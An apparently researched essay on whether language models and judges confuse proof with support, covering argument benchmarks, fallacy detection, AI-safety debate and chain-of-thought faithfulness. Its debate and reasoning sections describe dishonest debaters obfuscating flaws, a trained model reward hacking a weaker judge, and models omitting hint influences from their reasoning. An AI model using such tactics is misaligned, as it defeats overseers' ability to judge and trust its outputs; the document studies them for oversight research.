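Kierans and colleagues suspected that much of the problem was the format, and read one model's chain of thought to find out. Models often listed between three and six conclusions when the reference had only one. If one of five listed conclusions is right, precision is 1/5 and recall is 1, so

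F1 = 2 × (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 + 1) ≈ 0.33,

although the model has found the correct conclusion. In a follow-up with five newer models, telling them how many premises to list raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.49 to 0.67. With the instructions that suited it best, each of the five scored between 0.65 and 0.68 overall.

Removing the original passage hardly hurt the models' ability to recover conclusions, and some models improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose by between 0.13 and 0.27. The models could probably complete these famous arguments from memory, so the test is a poor guide to how they would handle unfamiliar ones.

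One of the arguments is about a machine that would give its user a lifetime of pleasure, cut off from reality. The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value, and there are three reference premises:

- If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse the machine.
- It is not irrational to refuse it.
- Refusing is rational because things like real friendship and knowledge are valuable in themselves.

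The first two premises already entail that pleasure and pain are not all that matters, which is very nearly the conclusion. A model that gave only those two would score just 0.8, because it missed the third reference premise. It would get the same score for any other two of the three, whether or not they proved the conclusion.

The scoring therefore measures overlap with a reference answer, and neither it nor the instructions distinguish proof from support. In their basic prompt, Kierans and colleagues ask the model what conclusion "follows from" the premises, then tell it to include all the conclusions that the premises support. They acknowledge that overlap can't show whether an inference is valid. They also have no human scores for comparison, and their marker agreed only moderately with a person.

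### Do models call good arguments fallacies?

Fallacy detection comes closer to measuring the critic's two mistakes. A model reads an argument and either names a fallacy or labels the argument "none" or "valid", which in these datasets means only that it isn't fallacious. Researchers can separately count the fallacies a model misses and the good arguments it calls fallacious.

A test can show whether models mistake good arguments for fallacies only if its dataset contains good arguments. The fallacy task in *ArgBench* (2026) uses a 2022 dataset by Zhijing Jin and colleagues in which every example is a fallacy, so it can't measure this error. The prompt also defines a fallacy as a failure in reasoning that makes an argument "invalid". A model that took "invalid" in the logician's sense would have to count every argument short of proof as a fallacy.

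Even datasets with a "none" category may not properly test whether models wrongly call good arguments fallacious. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, argue that the category is mostly leftovers, such as off-topic remarks, bare opinions and arguments unlike any of the fallacies. In a sample of 183 items from four datasets, two annotators found only three good arguments that used the same scheme as a fallacy. A model could therefore learn to call every appeal to an expert fallacious and rarely be marked wrong for it.

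To test this, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write good counterparts to fallacies from existing datasets. If the original argument about the climate cited a talk-show host, the counterpart might cite a climatologist. Another model filtered the results, and three people who checked 72 of the counterparts judged 67 of them to be good arguments. This is how often four models called arguments fallacious when they had to name the fallacy:

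| Model | Ordinary "none" items | Good counterparts to fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on fallacies in news comments | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

ModernBERT is a small classifier, while the others are general-purpose language models that answered without a chain of thought or task-specific training. On real fallacies, ModernBERT mostly erred in the opposite direction, labelling 76.9% of the ones it got wrong as "none" rather than as a different fallacy.

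A control tested whether the counterparts were harder just because a language model wrote them. Gemini also wrote arguments on the same topics using different schemes, and ModernBERT labelled 85.9% of these with the fallacy that matched their new scheme and only 0.4% with the original fallacy. So ModernBERT was responding to the kind of argument, and apparently treated an appeal to an expert as suspicious whether or not the person was really an expert. The three language models showed the same pattern, Haiku 4.5 about as strongly as ModernBERT and the other two less strongly.

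The language models' results also depended heavily on the question. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which fallacy it contained, all three models labelled the good counterparts fallacious less often than the ordinary "none" items, by 8 points for Sonnet 5, 26 for Qwen and 33 for Haiku. Being asked to name a fallacy may push a model towards the one the argument most resembles. These rates come from arguments written for the experiment, so they don't predict how often a model would wrongly call an argument fallacious in ordinary use.

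This scoring separates missed fallacies from false accusations. But a model that misses a fallacy hasn't necessarily treated the argument as proof, because "none" also covers arguments that only support their conclusions. A false accusation doesn't show that a model requires proof, either. The model might label the argument about Lund a fallacy because it resembles bad appeals to authority in the training data, and not because engineers can be wrong. A researcher could test this by changing the conclusion to "so there is good reason to think the bridge is safe". The model should withdraw its objection if it was requiring proof, but not if it was reacting to the mention of an expert.

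### From critical questions to written criticism

A critic who follows Walton has to find the right questions as well as judge the answers. In a 2025 competition on generating critical questions, organised by Blanca Calvo Figueras, Rodrigo Agerri and colleagues, systems read passages of argument and wrote three questions about each. A question was marked useful if its answer could weaken an argument in the passage. "Has Lund inspected the bridge?" is useful whether the answer is yes or no. A system could therefore write excellent questions and still make either mistake when judging the argument.

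Work on full written criticism began with tasks where faults are easier to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. People who read the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, did the same for computer code. Trainers had inserted bugs into some of the programs, so they knew what the model should find. On code with naturally occurring bugs, trainers preferred CriticGPT's criticism to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, partly because it made fewer trivial complaints and invented fewer problems, though it still invented some. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Missing bugs and inventing them correspond roughly to a critic's two mistakes, but a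 programmer can often check whether a bug is real by running the code.

Philosophical arguments can't be checked that way, so *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses expert ratings instead. Its dataset, LMCA, has 560 short texts that each defend a position on a subject such as philosophy or the risks of advanced AI, along with 1,461 objections to those positions. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the objections, and other researchers rated some of them too. A model's score depends on how closely its ratings match theirs. The researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85 out of 100, because the expert ratings are noisy.

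As of August 2026, the best models were still well below that level, though scores had been rising steadily since late 2024. LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20% comes from a consistency test, which checks, for example, that a model never rates "A and B" as more probable than A, since "A and B" entails A. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

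LMCA is the most relevant of these tests to criticising ordinary arguments, but its score combines two kinds of error. A model that is too strict might give a high rating to the objection that a defender hasn't proved their position, while one that is too lenient might give a low rating to an objection that exposes a serious gap. Comparing these errors would require separate results for objections that complain only about a lack of proof.

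### Judging research proposals

Sometimes a critic has to decide which of two plans is better when neither contains anything like a proof. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

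At first, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for scores that a researcher had revised after discussion and was strongly confident in. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one such researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

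The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. The other models, including Opus 5, did about as well as guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each result is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5's 60% is only narrowly above chance.

One cause seems to be that models paid too much attention to the question a proposal was meant to answer, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

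The right answers are also less certain than in a test of validity, because each is one researcher's confident opinion. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or help to form a considered view. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web.

Models do much better when they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate program ran each one and reported the result. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. It could use each result to correct a poor judgement, which a critic choosing between two untested proposals can't do.

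## Does the confusion affect the judging of AI debates?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Each debater has a strong reason to find the weak point in the other's argument and show it to the judge, who would otherwise have to find it alone. Developers can train models to win these debates, in the hope that true answers are the easiest to defend. A judge who can't tell proof from support might reward the wrong debater. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this, but the experiments so far weren't designed to test it.

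### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The proposal relies on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In one of their examples, a debater called Alice says that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. The judge can add, and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check them all. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the two counts have to add up to 170. Because the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong, and Bob, the other debater, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, they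 disagree about a single number, and the judge checks it.

The judge can ignore the rest of the range because each step is an entailment. If both counts were right, the total would be right, so if the total is wrong, at least one count must be wrong.

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, such as the step from three statements they both accept to a conclusion about "left adjoints". The judge doesn't need to know what a left adjoint is, because the form of the argument shows that the conclusion follows. If the statements only supported the conclusion, the judge would need to know more about the subject.

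### Why the kind of inference matters

A made-up example shows what changes when a step only supports its conclusion. The example is an analysis of how a debate should go, not an experimental finding.

Suppose a building has 100 freezers. Number 37 failed last night, and a batch of vaccine was in it. Alice wants to convince the judge that the vaccine was in a cold freezer all night, and could use either of these arguments:

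- All 100 freezers stayed cold all night. The vaccine was in one of them all night. So the vaccine was in a cold freezer all night.
- Exactly 99 of the 100 freezers stayed cold all night. The vaccine was in one of the 100 all night. So the vaccine was in a cold freezer all night.

The "all" argument is valid and its conclusion is false, so it must have a false premise. Bob can use the temperature log for freezer 37 to show the judge which premise is false.

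Both premises of the "99" argument are true, so if the rules let Bob challenge only premises, he will lose despite being right. He needs a defeater, such as a delivery record showing that the vaccine went into freezer 37. Without one, he can dispute how strongly the premises support the conclusion. If staff always put new vaccine in one of the ten oldest freezers, and the one that failed is among them, the chance that the vaccine stayed cold is 90%, not 99%. If Bob has no such information, the judge should side with Alice, and will reach the wrong verdict despite reasoning correctly.

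A judge who mistakes strong support for proof might check both premises of the "99" argument, find them true and ignore the delivery record. A judge who accepts only proof makes the opposite mistake. Even if the vaccine was in one of the 99 working freezers, Bob could object that Alice hasn't proved anything because one freezer failed, and this judge would agree. The same kind of objection fails against the "all" argument, which allows no exceptions if its premises are true. So a judge has to know whether the disputed step is a proof or only support to know which objections count.

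A similar problem affects a rule that keeps debates short. In the game Irving and colleagues propose, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. That defeats a proof that depends on every point, but it isn't enough against a convergent argument, such as one that cites a silent alarm and a technician's check at dawn as independent signs that the vaccine stayed cold. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its defender has overstated it. They warn that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

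Asking debaters how confident they are also affects how they should be rewarded, as Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update*, an account of experiments with human debaters. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 98% likely. Alice says 98%, and Bob says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be true, Bob wins 98% of the time. Training models to win would therefore teach them to present strong support as very close to proof.

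Barnes and Christiano's solution is a scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes. A standard rule of this kind gives each debater the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to the correct answer. Over 100 such claims, Bob would score about 0.02 points more than Alice on each of the 98 true ones, or 2 points in total. But he would score about 5.3 points less on each of the two false ones, or 10.6 in total, so Alice would have the higher overall score.

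Their debaters also exploited the gap between what words suggest and what they entail. A dishonest debater could make true claims that together suggested something false. For instance, Alice might say that the technician left no written report of a fault, when the technician had reported it by phone. Bob then has no false claim to challenge. Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to ask in every round which answer is better, given the claims made so far. Bob can use that question to dispute the step from Alice's claims to her conclusion. It would also help against the "99" argument, where the weakness is in the step rather than the premises.

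### When nobody can find the false premise

A valid argument for a false conclusion must have a false premise, but the debaters may be unable to find it. In the game with the primes, Bob could tell which half had the wrong count. But when Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was flawed, though neither knew where the flaw was. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

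Their simplest example uses the product of two large primes, a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice nevertheless argues that it is prime, by dividing the smaller numbers into two ranges and claiming that neither contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor is, which would take far too long to find out. If Bob guesses, Alice splits the chosen range again. Splitting every range 20 times would produce about a million ranges, at most two of which contain a factor, so almost any range the judge checks will support Alice.

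Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues "A; if A, then F; so F." Exactly one premise is false. If A is true, the second premise is false, because F is false. If A is false, the second premise is true when read as a material conditional. A debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which premise is false. Alice can defend each premise in the same way, which spreads the flaw over more and more steps.

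A judge could recognise every step of such an argument as valid and still not know whether to accept the conclusion. The premises entail the conclusion, but checking a few premises gives only some support for the others. Long honest arguments look much the same, with one debater defending every step and the other insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere. In Barnes and Christiano's examples of honest arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano think this is probably too much to ask.

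### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the game so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of them is to be true, and how likely each combination is. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and then breaks that claim down. The last claim is simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gets a small opening reward, and earns the rest of her points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, with more points for larger errors.

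Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten smaller ones. Exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can answer that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. The claim Alice picks will probably be true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, Bob will be off by at most about 1 point. So Alice gains very little by hiding the flaw.

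The paper proves that an honest estimator can hold its own, on average, against a dishonest prover without using much more computation. But an honest prover also needs protection, because a dishonest estimator could express a little unjustified doubt about many true claims. If Alice's conclusion depends on all of them, those small doubts can add up to a large one. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore requires her argument to be stable, which means that

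chance of getting the conclusion wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

Here ε is the largest chance of getting any one of the smaller claims wrong, and ρ is a fixed number. The inequality has to hold for every ε, however the errors are related. The lower ρ is, the more stable the argument. This definition corrects the one in the original preprint, which caused an error in the preprint's main theorem.

The paper's example of a stable claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies did. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, then on average at most 0.4 of them are wrong. The chance that ten or more are wrong is therefore at most 0.4 / 10 = 4%, so ρ is 4.

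By contrast, a proof might need 100 claims to be true. If exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, then each has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 100. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates when ρ is 4 and about a million when ρ is 100.

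The method therefore suits conclusions with a lot of independent evidence better than long proofs, although a proof is the stronger kind of argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters in future systems might write their mathematical claims as proofs that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on noisy evidence.

If the prover can't find a stable argument for a true claim, it loses. The method can't tell an unstable argument for a true claim from a dishonest argument, so it rejects both. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes the method less useful but not unsafe, because it gives no answer instead of a false one. The standard is strict, but it would still accept some claims that aren't proven, such as the one about the drug studies.

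However, stability doesn't solve the problem with the "99" argument about the freezers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' mathematical model allows for doubt about which of the smaller claims are true, but it assumes that the true answers to them always settle the larger claim. The results of 60 studies settle whether most studies found the drug effective, but not whether it works, because the studies might all share a bias. To argue that it works, Alice would have to add a claim such as "the studies share no serious bias", and somebody would have to judge that claim.

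### Early experiments

The first debate experiment, in Irving and colleagues' paper, used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, received only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In a debate, two programs with access to the whole image each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The judge chose the honest program's digit in 88.9% of cases.

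Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, for instance. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rules let the programs reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. Most of the strokes of a 5 would also fit an 8. A blank pixel where an 8 must have ink would have proved that the digit was not an 8, but the honest program wasn't allowed to show one. If they are right, some lies succeeded because the honest program could offer only support when it needed a proof. They didn't test this by changing the rule.

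Later experiments used language, including those in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), where debaters argued about a text and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Judges gave probabilities so that they could express doubt when they learned little from a debate. The paper suggests that, in the worst case, judges could decide only the debates in which one side gave positive proof, though this would make the method less powerful. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

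In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text the debaters had. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested whether debate can change a judge's mind. Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with each copy defending one statement in three turns. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

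Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = .028) but did not improve with consultancy. This is good evidence that debate helped people correct mistakes, though they started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only modestly above it.

People who were more confident after a debate were right more often. In the groups that judged a debate alone or before a discussion, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. If they meant the scale as a percentage, they overestimated how strongly the debate supported their answers. Their accuracy was also far below the 99% that some of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments required.

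The results for models were mixed. These judges received no instructions about what to believe beforehand:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

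Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant at the usual .05 level. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so its losses may come more from how it responds to persuasive text than from debate.

Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose slightly, from 91.4% to 93.4%, when its assigned belief was true, but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. This looks like the belief bias that Irving and colleagues worried judges might have, but the model may just have been following its instruction to hold the belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate.

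Having several judges helped people more than models. When groups of people voted, with confident votes counting more, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. None of the ways of combining judges significantly improved the models' accuracy over the whole procedure. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, an outnumbered copy switched to the majority's answer more often when it was right (25.8%) than when it was wrong (17.7%), so agreement between copies of a model is poor evidence that an argument is good.

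Judges may also respond to the way debaters present an argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical manipulation moved human judges 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side overall. The estimated effect of fallacies alone was not statistically significant.

### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether its final answers were right. When the judge's approval was the only reward, Flash soon learned to get wrong answers accepted. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, which researchers call reward hacking.

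In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and did not collapse as training went on. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training with the correct answers.

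This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time. Wells and colleagues (2026) report a similar experiment in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

One of the critic's main strategies was to point out steps that the solution had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. This is a fair criticism of a proof, but the judge was supposed to rule only on the answer, which can be right even if the solution has a gap. A judge who treats "not proved" as "false" would reject correct answers. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge who spots a flaw may have to solve the problem independently to check the answer. Counting how often the judge rejected a correct answer after a complaint about a missing step would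 show whether this confusion affects training.

They also expect judging to be harder outside mathematics, where a judge may struggle to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. A difference between their results and Carro and colleagues' could come from the subject matter, since a maths solution should consist of entailments and a debate about technology mostly relies on evidence. But the two studies also used different models, judges and measures, and only one of them trained its debaters, so comparing them is a poor test of this expectation.

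### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here varies whether the decisive step in a debate entails its conclusion or only supports it. A researcher could do this with pairs of debates like the two about the freezers, keeping the subject, length and debaters' style the same. In some of the debates where the step only supports its conclusion, Bob would have a real defeater, such as the delivery record. In others, Alice would be right, and Bob's only complaint would be that she hadn't proved it.

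Judges who mistake support for proof should do badly when Bob has a defeater. Those who insist on proof should do badly when Bob can only complain that the argument falls short of it. Results on the valid versions would show how often the same judges go wrong for other reasons, such as carelessness or a preference for one side's style.

The researcher could also ask each judge, after the verdict, whether the premises would guarantee the conclusion if they were true. If judges who answered wrongly chose the right debater as often as those who answered correctly, the confusion would do little harm to debate, even if it were common.

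## Do the steps of a model's written reasoning require its answer?

Someone reading a model's chain of thought has to find its weakest step without the help a debate judge gets from the opposing debater. Checking the premises is enough only if each step follows from the question and the earlier steps. The reader may also wonder whether the model used these steps to reach its answer or got there some other way.

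### Two meanings of "faithful"

Researchers use "faithful" in two senses, and a chain of thought can be faithful in either sense without being faithful in the other. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) calls a model's reasoning unfaithful when its steps don't entail their conclusions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) calls it unfaithful when it leaves out something that influenced the answer.

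Suppose a prompt contains three statements: all green-line trains stop at Elm Street, the 8:15 is a green-line train, and a railway expert thinks the 8:15 stops at Elm Street. The model repeats the first two statements and concludes that the 8:15 stops there. These steps entail the answer. But if the model gives the same answer when researchers delete the first two statements, and a different one when they delete the expert's opinion, then the answer came from the opinion rather than the written steps.

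Now suppose the prompt mentions no expert and states only that most green-line trains stop at Elm Street. The model writes that most green-line trains stop there, that the 8:15 is a green-line train, and that the 8:15 therefore stops there. When researchers change "most" to "few" in the written steps, the model's answer changes to no. The original steps helped produce the answer, but they don't entail it, because the 8:15 could be an exception.

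A reader can look for a counterexample using only the text, but finding out what produced an answer takes experiments on the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), for instance, puts errors into a chain of thought and measures their effect on what the model writes next.

### Do models mention what influenced them?

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models' written reasoning often leaves out what influenced their answers. As Young recounts, they added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

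In a larger test in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young repeated the test in 2026 with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to that option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought showed that the answer depended on the hint. On average, 69.7% did, and the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

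The results depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in the 2025 study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge counted more things as a mention, and that the model may have changed. Classifying the same chains in a second way gave Qwen3.5-27B a score of 98.9% instead of 68.3%. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since any new wording in a prompt can change an answer.

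Models mentioned the hint in 79.4% of cases when it came from a stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, so a user who saw only its final answers would be unlikely to learn about the hints.

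Hints may make models look less faithful than they are on hard problems, because a hint lets a model skip the work. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do well. But unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer yes both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?". At least one of the answers is wrong, but someone who read only one chain of reasoning might find no error in it.

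A model can disclose what influenced its answer without proving that answer. If it writes "the professor chose B, so the answer is B", it has disclosed its reason, but the professor's choice only supports B. A faithful report also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how much answers depended on steps other than the ones that should support them, and found no consistent link between this dependence and correctness.

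### When is a step correct?

Researchers usually check whether the steps entail the answer by testing each step separately. They have to decide what the checker receives, what makes a step correct and how to combine the verdicts.

A word problem from Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, shows why "correct" needs a definition. It rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. How much did it rain in April? Here are four steps that a model might write:

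| Step | What it cites | Entailed by that? | True? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained 0.46 inches in April. | March's rainfall and the difference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It rained 0.46 inches in April. | Only the difference | No | Yes | Yes |
| It rained in March. | March's rainfall | Yes | Yes | No |
| It rained 1.37 inches in the two months together. | March's rainfall and an earlier mistake that gave April 0.56 inches | Yes | No | No |

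Ling and colleagues call a reasoning step valid if its premises entail it, and a chain valid only if every step is. When they first asked GPT-3.5 to check whole chains at once, it accepted 97% of the valid chains but caught only 7% of the flawed ones.

They then had the model number the premises and list which ones each step used. The checker, again GPT-3.5, received only the step and the premises it cited. It accepted 85% of valid chains and caught 54% of flawed ones, a large improvement. But if half of all chains were flawed, about 35% of the chains it accepted would still be flawed.

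GPT-3.5 wrote the step in the table that cites only the difference, and the checker rejected it. Discarding chains with rejected steps slightly lowered the share of correct final answers, because some chains reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In another problem, GPT-3.5 had to subtract the chance of rolling two even numbers in a row (1/4) from the chance of rolling more than 3 on a die (1/2). It calculated the chances as 1/12 and 1/3 instead, but the difference is still 1/4, so its answer was right.

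The checker also allows common knowledge that isn't in the premises, such as that November has 30 days. A step passes if it follows from the cited premises and anything the checker treats as obvious. This is sensible for word problems, but it lets true statements pass without support.

EntailmentBank, a dataset of explanations for school science questions, has a looser standard for entailment. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) describes its 1,840 trees, which combine simple facts step by step into an answer. Each step is something "a person would typically infer", the definition of entailment from the early Recognising Textual Entailment challenges. A step can therefore count as an entailment when its conclusion is only very likely.

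*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can find the earliest wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions to maths problems, or report that there isn't one. A step can be wrong because of a bad calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. The benchmark ignores everything after the first error, because a later step can follow correctly from a wrong number.

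Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training found the solutions hard to check, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference answers. Knowing the answer makes a false step easier to spot, but it could also lead an annotator to accept a true step that the solution never justified. Belief bias similarly leads people to accept invalid syllogisms when they believe the conclusion.

Even so, the annotators found faulty steps in 3.5% of the correctly answered solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set. The solutions came from Qwen and Llama models released in 2024 or earlier, so current models may make fewer of these errors.

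Some checkers learn instead from labels that measure a step's usefulness. Math-Shepherd, which Zheng and colleagues tested, labels a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. A lucky guess that it rained 0.46 inches in April would get a high label, because a model that starts from the right answer will usually end with it. The LSAT pilot gave separate points for a right verdict and a right reason to avoid this problem.

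Newer methods often score these qualities separately. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) trains one model to judge whether a step is correct and another to judge its continuation. GPT-4.1 supplies the labels by picking the first incorrect step, so they reflect GPT-4.1's standard of correctness. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a logic program to test whether a step is entailed, whether it adds anything new and whether it contradicts what came before. A step that repeated an earlier one would pass the entailment test but earn nothing for novelty.

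*SymStep* (2026) checks only that a step doesn't contradict the steps already accepted. One of its puzzles is to match Adam, Beth and Chris with their jobs and drinks. Adam drinks tea and the doctor drinks coffee, so Adam isn't the doctor. Neither "Beth is the doctor" nor "Chris is the doctor" contradicts this, so a lucky guess would pass, although the model needs another clue to prove it.

### Translating steps into logic

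A solver is a program that can prove statements in formal logic. To use one, a language model first translates each sentence into a formula. The argument that all patients with a rash have measles, and that Ana has the rash, becomes

∀x (Rash(x) → Measles(x)), Rash(Ana), therefore Measles(Ana),

where ∀x means "for every x". The solver adds the opposite of the conclusion, ¬Measles(Ana), to the premises and looks for a situation in which all three formulas are true. Such a situation would be a counterexample. If the solver proves that there isn't one, the argument is valid.

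If premises contradict each other, no situation makes them all true, so any conclusion would count as following from them. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) therefore first check that the premises are consistent.

Ansari and Liza used a solver to check 386 proofs that people had written for a set of logic problems. Only 202 (52.3%) passed every check. 230 steps didn't follow from the premises they cited, but 191 of these did follow from the problem's full list of premises, so whether they pass depends on which premises the checker receives. The researchers examined the other 39 by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to bad translations and 7 to mistakes in the dataset, so a model that disagrees with a human-written proof may be right.

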